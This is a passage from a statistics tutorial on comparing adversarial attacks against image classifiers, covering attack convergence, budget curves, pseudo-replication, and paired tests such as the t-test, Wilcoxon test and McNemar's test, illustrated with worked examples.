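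Each attack should run long enough that doubling its iterations doesn't change its success rate. Five steps were too few for PGD on ViT-B, since quadrupling them raised its success rate from 55.0% to 86.6%. For ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on common image datasets, Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with full access to the model usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though attacking one model took a million. The doubled run must start from the beginning if the method sets its step sizes based on the total number of iterations, as APGD does.

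When the outcome is the loss, the doubling test should also use the loss, since the loss can keep growing after the success rate reaches 100%. Any increase from doubling the iterations also has to be small relative to the difference between the attacks. If A leads by 0.03 and doubling B's iterations raises its loss by 0.02, most of A's lead may be due to B stopping early.

Finally, an attack's success rate should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. Under the ℓ∞ norm with colours between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no model can then do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues stress that passing all their checks does not prove that an evaluation is sound.

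### When the loss falls as the budget grows

Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If M(ε) is the highest loss available for an image within budget ε, then

M(ε₁) ≤ M(ε₂) whenever ε₁ ≤ ε₂.

An attack that reaches a lower loss at the larger budget than at the smaller one has therefore missed a perturbation it found at the smaller budget. A single image is enough to show this without a significance test.

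FGSM does this by design because it always moves by the full budget. In the toy case from the first section, where a change δ raises the loss by 1.2δ − δ², FGSM gains 0.35 with a budget of 0.5 but only 0.20 with a budget of 1, even though the largest possible gain rises from 0.35 to 0.36. Rossolini's results show the same drop on real networks. Between 4/255 and 8/255, FGSM's success rate fell from 92.9% to 90.9% on ResNet-50, from 97.7% to 96.2% on VGG-16 and from 87.1% to 83.8% on WideResNet-101. It rose only on ViT-B.

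In a more dramatic case from the ballot study, Mahmood and colleagues ran APGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that each model classified correctly. They maximised either cross-entropy or a two-class version of DLR, which is the margin loss. The table shows robust accuracy for two of their models.

| Model and loss maximised | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
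| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, margin | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, VGG-16 gets every image wrong at 64/255 and then appears to recover at 255/255. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so the recovery cannot be real. ResNet-20 appears to become more robust as early as 8/255.

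For ResNet-20, the cause is at least partly known. On one image, the model's two logits were about 49 and −49. The computer rounded the smaller probability to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy was exactly zero and the attack had no direction to follow. The margin loss avoids this rounding by using the logits directly. The paper reports zero gradients for ResNet-20 and a small network called SimpleCNN, but only the rising accuracy for VGG-16. Rounding is a plausible explanation for VGG-16 too, especially since the margin loss removes the problem, but the paper does not show it directly.

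A paired test on ResNet-20 at 4/255 would show that the margin version of APGD is significantly stronger. That result would be correct for the two programs as run, but it would provide little evidence about which loss is better for a model whose gradients don't round to zero.

The success rate can fall even when an attack maximises the loss. With three or more classes, a larger budget may allow a change that has higher cross-entropy but leaves the answer correct, as in the earlier example with two possible changes. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss rise and fall together, so this can't explain the ballot results. Success can also fall when the attack is scored on something it did not optimise. Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned some of their attacked bubbles, and accuracy on the scans did not fall steadily for two models because the attack did not account for printer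 and scanner noise.

Researchers can repair a falling curve by keeping, for each image, the best perturbation found at any budget up to the current one. Both attacks should get the same repair, and the extra runs should count toward their computation. The original curve is still worth reporting because the repair hides the fault.

### What counts as one observation

Running two attacks on 1,000 images with 3 seeds at 5 budgets produces 15,000 paired differences. For a claim about one model, the image is the unit of analysis, so only 1,000 of these differences are independent. If attack A does better on an image with one seed, it will probably do better with the next. Treating the repeats as new evidence is called pseudo-replication. The budgets are not replicates either, since the comparison at each budget addresses a slightly different question. A later section covers tests that combine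 budgets.

Treating repeated runs on the same image as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Suppose both attacks are run 15 times on each of 1,000 images, and the standard deviation of the paired difference is 0.4 between images and 0.2 between repeats on the same image. The correct standard error of the overall mean is √((0.16 + 0.04/15)/1,000), or 0.0128. Treating the 15,000 paired differences as independent gives √(0.20/15,000), or 0.0037, which is 3.5 times too small. If the attacks were equally strong, a test at the 5% level using the smaller standard error would give a false positive about 57% of the time.

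The simplest solution is to average over seeds first and analyse one number per image. Here are four images with three seeds each:

| Image | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The overall mean is 0.2. The four image means have a standard deviation of 0.327, so the standard error is 0.327/√4 = 0.163. Treating the twelve numbers as independent gives a standard error of 0.089.

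A cluster-robust standard error gives the same answer without averaging first. To compute it, we subtract the overall mean from every difference, add up what remains within each image, then square the four totals and sum them. The totals are 1.2, 0, −1.2 and 0, and their squares sum to 2.88. Dividing by 12² gives 0.02, and the usual correction for a small number of clusters, 4/3, raises it to 0.0267. The square root is 0.163. This method is more useful when images have different numbers of seeds, or when the images come in groups, such as frames from one video or scans of one patient, in which case each group is a cluster. The method is unreliable with only a few clusters.

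Success and failure can be averaged in the same way, but some tests need a single yes or no for each image. Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds and took the majority result for each image. They calculated confidence intervals from the 713 images instead of the 2,139 runs, and the interval for ARMOR++ was 40.7% to 48.0%. Counting every run would have made it about 1.7 times narrower, even though the extra runs used the same images.

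A majority vote does change what the success rate means:

| Chance that one run succeeds | Average of three | Majority of three | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Compared with averaging over seeds, a majority vote lowers the score on images where the attack usually fails and raises it on images where the attack usually succeeds. The standard deviation of ARMOR++'s overall success rate between seeds was at most 1.2 points, but the vote may still have made a substantial difference, because individual images can switch between success and failure while the total stays about the same. Either the average or the majority vote is acceptable if both attacks are scored the same way.

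### One model or models in general

When a claim is about a class of networks rather than a single network, the unit of analysis is the model. Researchers average the paired differences within each model and then analyse one average per model.

The ballot study shows how different the two analyses can be. At 32/255, for the six models trained on the larger greyscale dataset, the extra success of the margin version of APGD over the cross-entropy version was:

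| Model | Extra success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 49.8 |
| VGG-16 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 64.7 |
| CaiT | 0 |
| Twins | 0 |

The margin loss has a mean advantage of 19.0 points. Treating the 6,000 attacked images as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points and make the margin loss seem overwhelmingly better. With the six models as the units, the standard error is 12.2 points, so the mean is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The mean is also a poor summary because the whole advantage comes from SimpleCNN and ResNet-20, the two models on which the researchers documented zero gradients. The choice of loss makes almost no difference on the other four.

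Even six is an optimistic count, because all six models learned from the same data and may share weaknesses as a result. The deepfake study has a similar problem, because its three surrogate detectors (the models used to build the attack) and two target detectors all started from weights trained on ImageNet and were then trained on the same deepfake data. Korgialas and colleagues acknowledge that the shared ImageNet training may help attacks carry over from surrogates to targets, and suggest a control with an independently initialised target. They also limit their claim to the two target architectures they tested.

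If the results of any two models have a correlation of r, m models provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, six models provide as much as 2.4 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this above 3.3. Estimating r requires models trained on different datasets, because an effect that one dataset has on all its models shifts their results together and leaves the spread between them unchanged.

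## Choosing a test for loss at one budget

Suppose a researcher has run attacks A and B on equal terms at a budget of 4/255 and has one paired difference (A minus B) for each of ten images:

+0.31, +0.12, −0.05, +0.44, +0.08, +0.22, −0.15, +0.60, +0.03, +0.27

Attack A reaches the higher loss on eight of the ten images, and the mean difference is 0.187. A real comparison needs far more images, but ten are few enough to check most of the arithmetic by hand.

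| Test | Two-sided p | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.029 | Mean, 0.187 | 0.02 to 0.35 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | 0.031 | Mean, 0.187 | – |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.037 | Hodges–Lehmann estimate, 0.175 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| Sign test | 0.109 | Share of images where A wins, 80% | 44% to 97% |
| Paired bootstrap | about 0.006 | Mean, 0.187 | 0.06 to 0.32 |

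Four of the p-values are below 0.05 and one is not, so a researcher who ran all five tests could choose which conclusion to report. The results differ because the tests use different parts of the data and have different null hypotheses. All five assume that the images are independent.

### The paired t-test

The t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.228, so the standard error is 0.228/√10 = 0.0721, and t = 0.187/0.0721 = 2.59. The p-value comes from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of images. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal because the standard deviation is estimated from only ten images. The 95% interval is 0.187 ± 2.262 × 0.0721.

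The null hypothesis is that the population mean difference is zero, and the estimand is that mean. The test requires the sample mean to be approximately normal, which the central limit theorem ensures for a large enough sample with finite variance. The losses themselves don't have to be normally distributed, although people often think they do. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that only two place the normality assumption on the sample mean.

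Urbano studied how to compare search systems on the same queries, which has the same structure as comparing attacks on the same images. He simulated 100,000 samples from each of several populations whose mean difference was zero, and counted how often each test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The populations varied in skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

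| Skewness | t-test, n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | Wilcoxon, n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 49.3% | 100% | 100% |

When the differences are skewed, the t-test's error rate returns to 5% as the sample grows, while the Wilcoxon test's rises towards 100%. Such skew is common in real data. Of 53,703 real pairs of search systems, roughly half had a skewness above 0.5 in one direction or the other, and a tenth had one above 1.5. Differences in cross-entropy could easily be more skewed, since cross-entropy has no upper limit. When the differences were symmetric but heavy-tailed, both tests' error rates stayed close to 5% with 50 or more observations.

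The t-test can still fail when the mean depends heavily on rare images. Suppose the difference is +5 on one image in 51 and −0.1 on the rest, so that the population mean is zero. A sample of 50 images has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare images. Every difference is then close to −0.1, and the t-test gives a very small p-value in favor of B. A sample of 1,000 images contains about 20 of the rare images, and the false positive rate is close to 5%.

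### Counting sign patterns

The sign-flip, Wilcoxon and sign tests share the null hypothesis that the labels A and B are interchangeable on every image. Under this hypothesis, each difference keeps its size but is equally likely to be positive or negative, so ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sign patterns. Each test counts the patterns at least as extreme as the observed one, but the tests define "extreme" differently.

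The sign-flip permutation test uses the mean. The absolute values of the ten differences add up to 2.27, and the two negative ones (0.05 and 0.15 in size) account for 0.20 of that, so the observed mean is 0.187. A sign pattern has a mean at least this large if its negative differences add up to 0.20 or less in size. Sixteen patterns qualify: one with no negatives, five with one, eight with two and two with three. Another sixteen have a mean of −0.187 or less, so p = 32/1,024 = 0.031.

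Three of the sixteen totals, including the observed one, equal 0.20 exactly. Rounding error can make the program count a tie as less extreme than the observed total, so the comparison should allow a tiny tolerance. With 1,000 images there are too many patterns to list, so software draws a random set of, for example, 9,999 patterns, adds the observed one, and reports the share of the 10,000 that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

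The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes with ranks, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest:

| Difference | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.31 | +0.44 | +0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The negative ranks add up to 2 + 5 = 7 and the positive ones to 48. Nineteen sign patterns have a negative rank sum of 7 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 19/1,024 = 0.037. Sixteen of these patterns were also counted in the sign-flip test. In the other three, the differences with negative signs are 0.22 alone, 0.27 alone, or 0.03 and 0.22 together. Their rank sums are 6, 7 and 7, but the sign-flip test excludes them because the negative differences in each total more than 0.20 in size.

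For larger samples, software uses a normal approximation. *Communication-Efficient Distribution-Free Inference Over Networks* (2023) gives the mean of the positive rank sum under the null hypothesis as n(n + 1)/4 and the variance as n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. Here these are 27.5 and 96.25, so the rank sum of 48 is 2.09 standard deviations above the mean. The approximate p-value is also 0.037.

The sign test ignores the sizes of the differences and counts every pattern with at most two negatives. There are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of these, so p = 112/1,024 = 0.109. The result would be the same if A's two losses to B had been the largest differences instead of two of the smaller ones. Discarding the sizes usually reduces power, and in this example it turns a significant result into a non-significant one.

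In exchange, the sign test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If no difference is exactly zero, its null hypothesis is that A wins on half of the population's images, which is the same as a median difference of zero. The other two tests have a stricter null hypothesis, that the differences are distributed symmetrically about zero.

Symmetry holds automatically if A and B are the same program. It need not hold for two different attacks with the same mean loss, because one may be slightly worse on most images and much better on a few. The sign-flip test of the mean is still approximately valid in large samples, because when the population mean is zero, the flipped means have approximately the same normal distribution as the observed mean, even if the differences are skewed. Urbano notes that earlier studies of permutation and bootstrap tests on search data generally found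 correct error rates, but that nobody has yet tested those methods with the simulations he ran on the Wilcoxon test.

### What the Wilcoxon test estimates

Many papers describe the Wilcoxon test as a test of medians. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents, says it tests for a difference between the medians of two related groups. *FairLENS* (2024), which evaluates speech recognition, correctly gives the null hypothesis as symmetry about zero, but then interprets a rejection as a difference between the two medians. As the earlier three-image example showed, a difference between medians isn't even the same quantity as the median of the paired differences.

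The Wilcoxon test can be invalid even when the median difference is zero. Suppose half of the differences are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0, and the other half evenly between 0 and 2. The median is zero, so the sign test would be valid. But the positive differences are usually larger in magnitude, so they get the higher ranks, and with enough images the Wilcoxon test would reject almost every time. *The robusTest package* (2022) makes the same general point that, without further assumptions, the test is not correctly calibrated for a median of zero. Urbano calls it a test of the median, but adds that it is legitimate as a test of the mean only when the differences are symmetric. The mean and median are equal in that case.

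The quantity that matches the test is the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two differences drawn at random. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is its sample version. *A framework for paired-sample hypothesis testing for high-dimensional data* (2023) gives the formula as

median of (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)/2 over all pairs with i ≤ j,

where each difference is also paired with itself. Ten differences produce 55 such averages. Of these, 48 are positive and 7 are negative, which are exactly the two rank sums. The middle one, the average of 0.08 and 0.27, is 0.175.

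The same list of averages gives a confidence interval. With ten images, the Wilcoxon test rejects at the 5% level when the smaller rank sum is 8 or less, so the interval runs from the ninth smallest average to the ninth largest, 0.03 to 0.355. The interval also assumes that the differences are symmetric about the true value. If they are skewed, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate still estimates the pseudomedian, but the ordinary test and interval are no longer reliable. *The robusTest package* provides a corrected test with the right error rate in large samples.

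### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. A program draws ten differences from the list at random, with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. It records their mean, then repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The simplest 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded means, here about 0.06 to 0.32. The bootstrap is paired because each draw keeps A's and B's results on an image together. If each image has several seeds, the program should draw images at random and include the results from all seeds for each image drawn.

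To compute a p-value, the program first subtracts 0.187 from every difference so that their mean is zero, as the null hypothesis assumes. It then resamples from these shifted differences. The p-value is the share of resampled means that lie at least 0.187 from zero, which is about 0.6%.

That p-value is far below the t-test's, but it is not better evidence, because with ten images the simple bootstrap understates the uncertainty. The ten values vary less around their own mean than the population does, so the bootstrap's standard error is 0.068 instead of 0.072. The simple bootstrap also ignores the uncertainty in the standard deviation, which the t-test accounts for by multiplying by 2.262 instead of the normal approximation's 1.96. The bootstrap-t, which recalculates t in every resample, corrects most of this. At 1,000 images, both problems are negligible.

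The bootstrap is most useful for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as a trimmed mean (which leaves out a fixed share of the largest and smallest differences) or the ratio of two average losses. It doesn't assume symmetry or normality, but the sample must resemble the population. If the sample is missing the rare images that determine the mean, resampling cannot make up for their absence.

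### Outliers

The next table shows the effect of changing the largest difference from +0.60 to +6.0. The last column uses the example from the discussion of means and medians, where A was 0.1 behind on nine images and 5 ahead on the tenth.

| Test | Original p | +0.60 becomes +6.0 | Nine at −0.1, one at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Sign-flip test of the mean | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
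| Wilcoxon | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.092 |
| Sign test | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.021 |

Making A's best result ten times better changes the t-test's result from significant to non-significant. The mean rises about fourfold, to 0.727, but the standard deviation rises about eightfold. Losing significance is reasonable for a claim about the mean, because most of the estimated advantage now depends on a single image. The Wilcoxon result does not change, since +6.0 still has rank 10, and neither does the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, calls the signed-rank test robust to outliers for this reason. The sign-flip result also stays the same, because the largest difference is positive in all sixteen sign patterns counted on A's side.

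In the last column, A is better by 0.41 on the mean, but B is significantly better by the sign test because it wins on nine out of ten images. The sign-flip test gives p = 1 because every possible pattern of sign flips gives a mean at least 0.41 from zero. These results are compatible because the mean and the share of wins are different estimands.

An outlier in attack data is often a genuine result, so deleting it changes the estimand. The first step is to check that the attacked image is within the budget and that a numerical error didn't cause the loss. If the outlier is genuine and the claim is about average loss, it should stay in the analysis. A researcher who doesn't want a few images to dominate can choose a trimmed mean or a bounded outcome before seeing the results.

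### Zeros and ties

The difference in loss is exactly zero when both attacks end at the same loss. Some programs avoid taking the logarithm of zero by replacing any probability below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², which caps the cross-entropy at 27.6. If both attacks reach the cap, the difference is zero even if their uncapped losses differ. A very confident model's loss can also round to zero under both attacks, as could happen with the vanishing gradients in the ballot study.

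Suppose the researcher adds ten more images, and both attacks saturate on all of them. The t-test includes the ten zero differences, so the mean difference falls by half, to 0.094, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.18 and a p-value of 0.035. The sign-flip test also uses the lower mean, but its p-value remains 0.031 because changing the sign of zero has no effect.

The Wilcoxon test usually drops zero differences. According to Urbano, Wilcoxon himself proposed this, and it is still the default in software. The test's p-value therefore remains 0.037, and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate from the remaining ten images is still 0.175, whereas the estimate from all twenty would be 0.04. Pratt's method, which many programs offer, ranks the zeros with the other differences before dropping them, and gives p = 0.039. The sign test also drops zeros, so its estimand becomes A's share of wins among the images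 where the attacks differ. McNemar's test, covered in the next section, similarly drops images on which both attacks succeed or both fail.

Reporting the number of zero differences shows readers how much of the sample a test ignored. If a cap or rounding produced the zeros, no test can recover the true differences from the data. It is then better to recompute the loss from the logits at higher precision, or to use the margin loss.

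Ties between nonzero differences are less serious. The Wilcoxon test gives differences of equal size the average of their ranks. In Urbano's example, the differences −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 have ranks 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, so the positive rank sum is 6.5. With ties, the standard exact tables no longer apply, and the normal approximation needs the corrections for ties and zeros that *FairLENS* describes. Some ties come from rounding and can be avoided. For example, rounding the original ten differences to one decimal place would tie 0.08 with 0.12 and turn 0.03 into a zero.

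### One-sided tests

In the example, a one-sided test in favour of A halves the p-value of each sign-pattern test, to 0.016 for the sign-flip test, 0.019 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.055 for the sign test. The t-test's p-value falls to about 0.015.

These p-values are valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data. *Ambig-SWE* compares agents that have more information with agents that have less, so the design of the experiment justifies the expected direction. A direction is harder to justify for a new attack, because the attack's designers would want to know if it were worse than the old one.

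In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026) used one-sided Wilcoxon tests to compare codecs on attacked images. These codecs use neural networks to compress and restore images. The tests paired two codecs' scores under attack instead of two attacks' scores on one model, but the statistical problem is the same. They tested 13 codecs at two compression levels each and marked in a table every case in which the row's codec significantly outperformed the column's.

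Their grid includes tests in both directions for each pair, so nobody had to choose a direction after seeing the data. Two one-sided tests at 5% amount to one two-sided test at 10%. However, the authors also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests (a later section covers it), and their description of it counts both directions.

The authors chose the Wilcoxon test because it suits paired data and does not assume normality, but they do not mention symmetry. If the differences between two codecs are skewed, a tick could reflect the shape of the distribution instead of a higher average score. Urbano points out that correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a test whose own error rate is wrong. The grids show only ticks, and a Hodges–Lehmann estimate for each pair would have shown how large the differences are.

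Bychkov and colleagues combined results from several attacks, but when describing the tests they don't say whether each image contributed one averaged score or a separate score for each attack. Separate scores would not be independent, for the same reason that scores from repeated seeds are not.

### Letting a normality test choose

Many researchers first run a Shapiro–Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data come from a normal distribution. They use the Wilcoxon test if it rejects and the t-test if it does not. *SciCom Wiki* (2025), which evaluates a digital library of science videos and podcasts, did this separately for five tasks. It used the Wilcoxon test for four tasks, including one with a Shapiro–Wilk p-value of 0.046, and the t-test for the fifth, which had a Shapiro–Wilk p-value of 0.13. It reports all five results in one table, although the two tests have different null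 hypotheses.

On the ten loss differences, the Shapiro–Wilk test gives a p-value of about 0.99, so this rule would choose the t-test. But ten images are too few to detect most departures from normality. *Against normality testing* (Frumento, 2023) illustrates the problem with two simulated datasets. The test does not reject normality for a visibly lopsided sample of 25 (p = 0.116), but does reject it for a symmetric, bell-shaped sample of 1,000 (p = 0.002). Among 292 real variables, the test rejected normality for 24% of those with at most 30 observations and for all 14 of those with more than 250.

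A typical attack comparison uses 1,000 images, so the rule would almost always choose the Wilcoxon test. But the t-test is safest at that sample size, which is also where Urbano found the Wilcoxon test most sensitive to skewness.

The first test also affects the error rate of the second. In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) drew pairs of independent samples of 30 observations each from the same exponential distribution. Among pairs that passed the Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level, the t-test gave false positives 15.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% without the first test. The samples that passed were unusual ones that happened to look normal. *What have I got against the Shapiro-Wilk test?* (2019) explains that the reported p-value and confidence interval are then wrong, because they assume the researcher would have run the t-test whatever the data looked like.

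In the same simulations by Rochon and colleagues, however, the false positive rate of the whole procedure stayed near 5%, because heavily skewed samples rarely passed the first test and the rank test handled the rest correctly. They concluded that the first test is unnecessary but seems to do little harm. This result probably does not carry over to paired differences. Rochon and colleagues drew both samples from one distribution, which makes the null hypothesis of their rank test true. A single set of skewed differences with a mean of zero violates the null hypothesis of the signed-rank test, so a researcher following the procedure would use a test that rejects too often.

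Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, are more sympathetic to checking and show that a preliminary check can improve on always using the same test under certain conditions. But they note that a normality test is poorly suited to choosing the better of the two tests, because the t-test also works better for some non-normal data. They add that a procedure that switches between tests needs one hypothesis that covers both.

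Frumento also wants researchers to stop testing for normality, but he recommends a rank test by default, whereas Urbano's simulations support the t-test. The disagreement is partly about what is being compared. Frumento simulated independent samples that were either identical or shifted by a constant, and in a footnote he tells readers who want to compare means to use a t-test.

Rank tests sometimes have much more power than t-tests, but power alone gives no general reason to prefer them. In Frumento's simulation of a population with a small cluster of outliers, with 25 observations in each group, the rank test detected a shift 90% of the time and the t-test 43%. With normal data, the figures were 39% and 41%. In one comparison by Rochon and colleagues, which used two exponential distributions with different means and 50 observations in each group, the t-test had the higher power, 92% against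 84%. *Testing for normality in regression models* found that switching to a rank test after a failed normality test gained almost no power, even with skewed data.

It is still worth plotting the differences in a histogram or a quantile plot (which sets the observed values against those expected from a normal distribution). Either plot shows outliers, clusters of zeros and strong skewness, and often reveals a bug in one of the attacks. But researchers should choose the test based on the claim they want to make, and they can do so before running either attack.

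| Claim or situation | Test | Report with it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes more loss on average, with hundreds of images | Paired t-test | Mean difference and interval | A few rare images do not decide the mean |
| The same claim with only tens of images | Sign-flip test of the mean | Mean difference and t interval | Differences roughly symmetric; if not, collect more images |
| A has a typical advantage, with some outliers | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Hodges–Lehmann estimate and interval, number of zeros | Differences symmetric |
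| The pseudomedian favours A, with skewed differences | Corrected signed-rank test | Hodges–Lehmann estimate, number of zeros | Large sample |
| A beats B on most images where they differ | Sign test | Share of wins, number of zeros | Independent images |
| A leads on a trimmed mean, a ratio or another summary | Paired bootstrap | That summary and its interval | Large sample, with whole images resampled |

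## Testing success and failure at one budget

When the outcome is success instead of loss, each image has one of four results. Both attacks fool the model, only A does, only B does, or neither does. Suppose two attacks at 4/255 give these counts on 1,000 images that the model classified correctly beforehand:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| A fails | 22 | 478 | 500 |
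| Total | 482 | 518 | 1,000 |

A's success rate is 50.0% and B's is 48.2%. The 460 images that both attacks break add equally to both rates, so the difference comes entirely from the 62 discordant pairs, the images that exactly one attack breaks. A alone breaks 40 of these and B alone breaks 22, so the difference is (40 − 22)/1,000, or 1.8 points.

### McNemar's test

The same subtraction works for the whole population. A's success rate is the probability that both attacks succeed plus the probability that only A does, and B's is the first of these plus the probability that only B does. The two rates are equal exactly when "only A" and "only B" are equally likely. If they are, each discordant image is like the toss of a fair coin. With b images broken only by A and c broken only by B, the null hypothesis therefore implies that

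b follows a Binomial(b + c, 1/2) distribution, given the total b + c.

In the example, this distribution has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3.9. The probability of 40 or more is 0.015, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.030. This is the exact version of McNemar's test. It is also the sign test from the previous section, applied to differences of +1, −1 and 0.

Other versions of the test give somewhat different p-values. The normal approximation uses z = (b − c)/√(b + c), here 18/7.87 = 2.29. A continuity correction first subtracts 1 from |b − c|. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact two-sided p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares these versions, and the last two columns below come from its medical examples, one with 161 patients and one with 21.

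| Version | 40 against 22 | 16 against 6 | 7 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Normal approximation | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| With continuity correction | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

The last column is easy to check. Eight coin tosses have 256 possible outcomes. One has no tails, and eight have exactly one tail. The exact p-value is 2 × 9/256 = 0.070, and subtracting 8/256 gives the mid-p value of 0.039.

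The same arithmetic shows why the exact test is conservative. With eight discordant pairs, a split of 8 to 0 gives p = 0.008 and the next most extreme split gives 0.070, so rejecting below 0.05 produces a false positive rate of only 0.8%. Fagerland and colleagues calculated error rates in 9,595 settings with up to 100 pairs. The false positive rate reached at most 3.7% for the exact test, just under 5% for the mid-p test, and 5.4% for the normal approximation. They advise against using the exact test or the continuity correction in any situation.

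That advice may be a little strong for someone who wants a guaranteed limit on false positives, since only the exact test among these four provides one. Mid-p is the better default for most comparisons of attacks. Researchers should choose the version before seeing the results, because a split of 16 to 6 is significant under only two of the four.

As with loss, repeated runs on the same image are not new observations. Counting three nearly identical runs of each attack separately would change the split to 120 to 66 and lower the p-value to about 0.0001.

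### What an unpaired test would find

A test for two independent proportions uses only the success rates, 50.0% and 48.2%. On the same data, it gives a p-value of 0.42 and a 95% interval for the difference from −2.6 to 6.2 points, which shows no clear difference. The two outcomes have a correlation of 0.88 across images, so by the formula in the first section, pairing gives the same precision as an unpaired test with about eight times as many images.

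A reader can't recover the paired result from the two success rates alone. The same rates could have come from 18 discordant images, all in A's favour, or from several hundred, instead of 62.

### An interval for the difference

McNemar's test ignores the images on which the attacks agree, so a split of 40 to 22 gives the same p-value whether it came from 100 images or 10,000. The difference in success rates would be 18 points in the first case and 0.18 in the second. A paper should therefore report an interval as well, and the standard 95% interval is

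(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For the example this is 1.8 ± 1.5 points, or 0.3 to 3.3.

The formula works badly when there are few discordant pairs. If there are none among 1,000 images, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the difference between the attacks is known exactly. The interval can also extend past 100%. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, gives the example of a 98 to 0 split among 100 pairs, where the upper limit is 100.7%. Across 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, the standard interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average.

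An "exact" interval that treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed did even worse, at 78%. Fixing that number is harmless when testing for no difference, but the size of the difference depends on how common discordant pairs are, and the interval leaves out that uncertainty. If 14 of 50 pairs are discordant and all 14 favor the same attack, the interval's upper limit is 28%, the same as the estimate.

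Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, propose a simple correction and report that it performs as well as the best available methods. The correction adds 1 to each discordant count and 2 to the number of images, then applies the standard formula, as shown in the R code in *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (contingencytables, 2024).

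| Split among 1,000 images | Standard interval, in points | Bonett–Price interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 22 | 0.26 to 3.34 | 0.24 to 3.36 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.06 to 0.94 | −0.02 to 1.02 |
| 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

The adjustment hardly changes the interval with 62 discordant pairs, but with five it moves the lower limit across zero. For a 5 to 0 split, the exact p-value is 0.0625, which agrees with the adjusted interval, but the mid-p value is 0.031, which does not. Tests and intervals use different approximations and sometimes disagree this close to the threshold, where the evidence is weak whichever one a researcher prefers. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to the R package ratesci, recommends a more elaborate interval that corrects for skewness, citing work still under review.

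### Thirty McNemar tests in one paper

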